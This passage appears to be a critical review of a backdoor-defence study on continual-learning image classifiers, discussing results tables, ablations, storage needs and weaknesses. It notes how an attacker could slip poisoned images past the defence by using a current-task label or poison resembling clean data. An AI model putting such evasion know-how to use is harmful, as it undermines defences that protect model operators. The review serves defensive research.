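| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 93.2 | 90.9–92.2 | 0.07–0.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 93.5 | 91.2–92.1 | 0.15–1.20 |

These results are very good, though each comes from a single run. The comparison with eleven other methods is less informative because the new system made six passes over the data, while the others were set to make one. Two pairs of entries for different methods or datasets are also identical to the second decimal place, which suggests copying errors.

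A separate experiment, repeated three times on CIFAR-100 with a small white square as the trigger, shows which parts of the system matter.

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.2 | 0.08 |
| Without recovery | 91.4 | 0.14 |
| Without purification or recovery | 89.9 | 27.5 |
| Without separate experts | 35.0 | 0.10 |

Purification accounted for nearly all of the protection against the backdoor, and the separate experts prevented forgetting. Recovery made no clear difference. In another test it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%, but that version lacked the sixth step, which chooses the expert by class averages. That step may make recovery unnecessary.

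The first step may have made purification look better than it is. In at least one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker always used a label from the first task. That label isn't on the allowed list for the other four tasks, so the list alone would expose every poisoned image in those tasks. If the main experiments worked the same way, most of the poison was easy to find. If an attacker chose a label from the current task instead, the poison would get past the list and only the grouping step could catch it.

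The system stores no old images. For each task it keeps an expert of about 500,000 parameters (2 megabytes at four bytes each), along with the class averages and a reference gradient for each class. An operator who must delete images could therefore use it, although the averages still summarise the deleted data. The operator also needs the list of allowed classes and a pretrained model free of backdoors. The second requirement is a problem because a downloaded model is one of the likeliest places for the single-task attack. The operator must also control the training to purify anything, so Lin and colleagues must have tested a weaker attacker than one who runs the training for a whole task.

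All three attacks used wrong labels. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that purification may fail if poisoned images closely resemble clean ones in the pretrained model's features, and they did not test poison designed to evade the defence. A supplier who poisons a whole class would also leave no clean group to keep. Where purification works, it gives the operator a list of suspicious images that a person can inspect before deleting the task's data, which the decoy does not.
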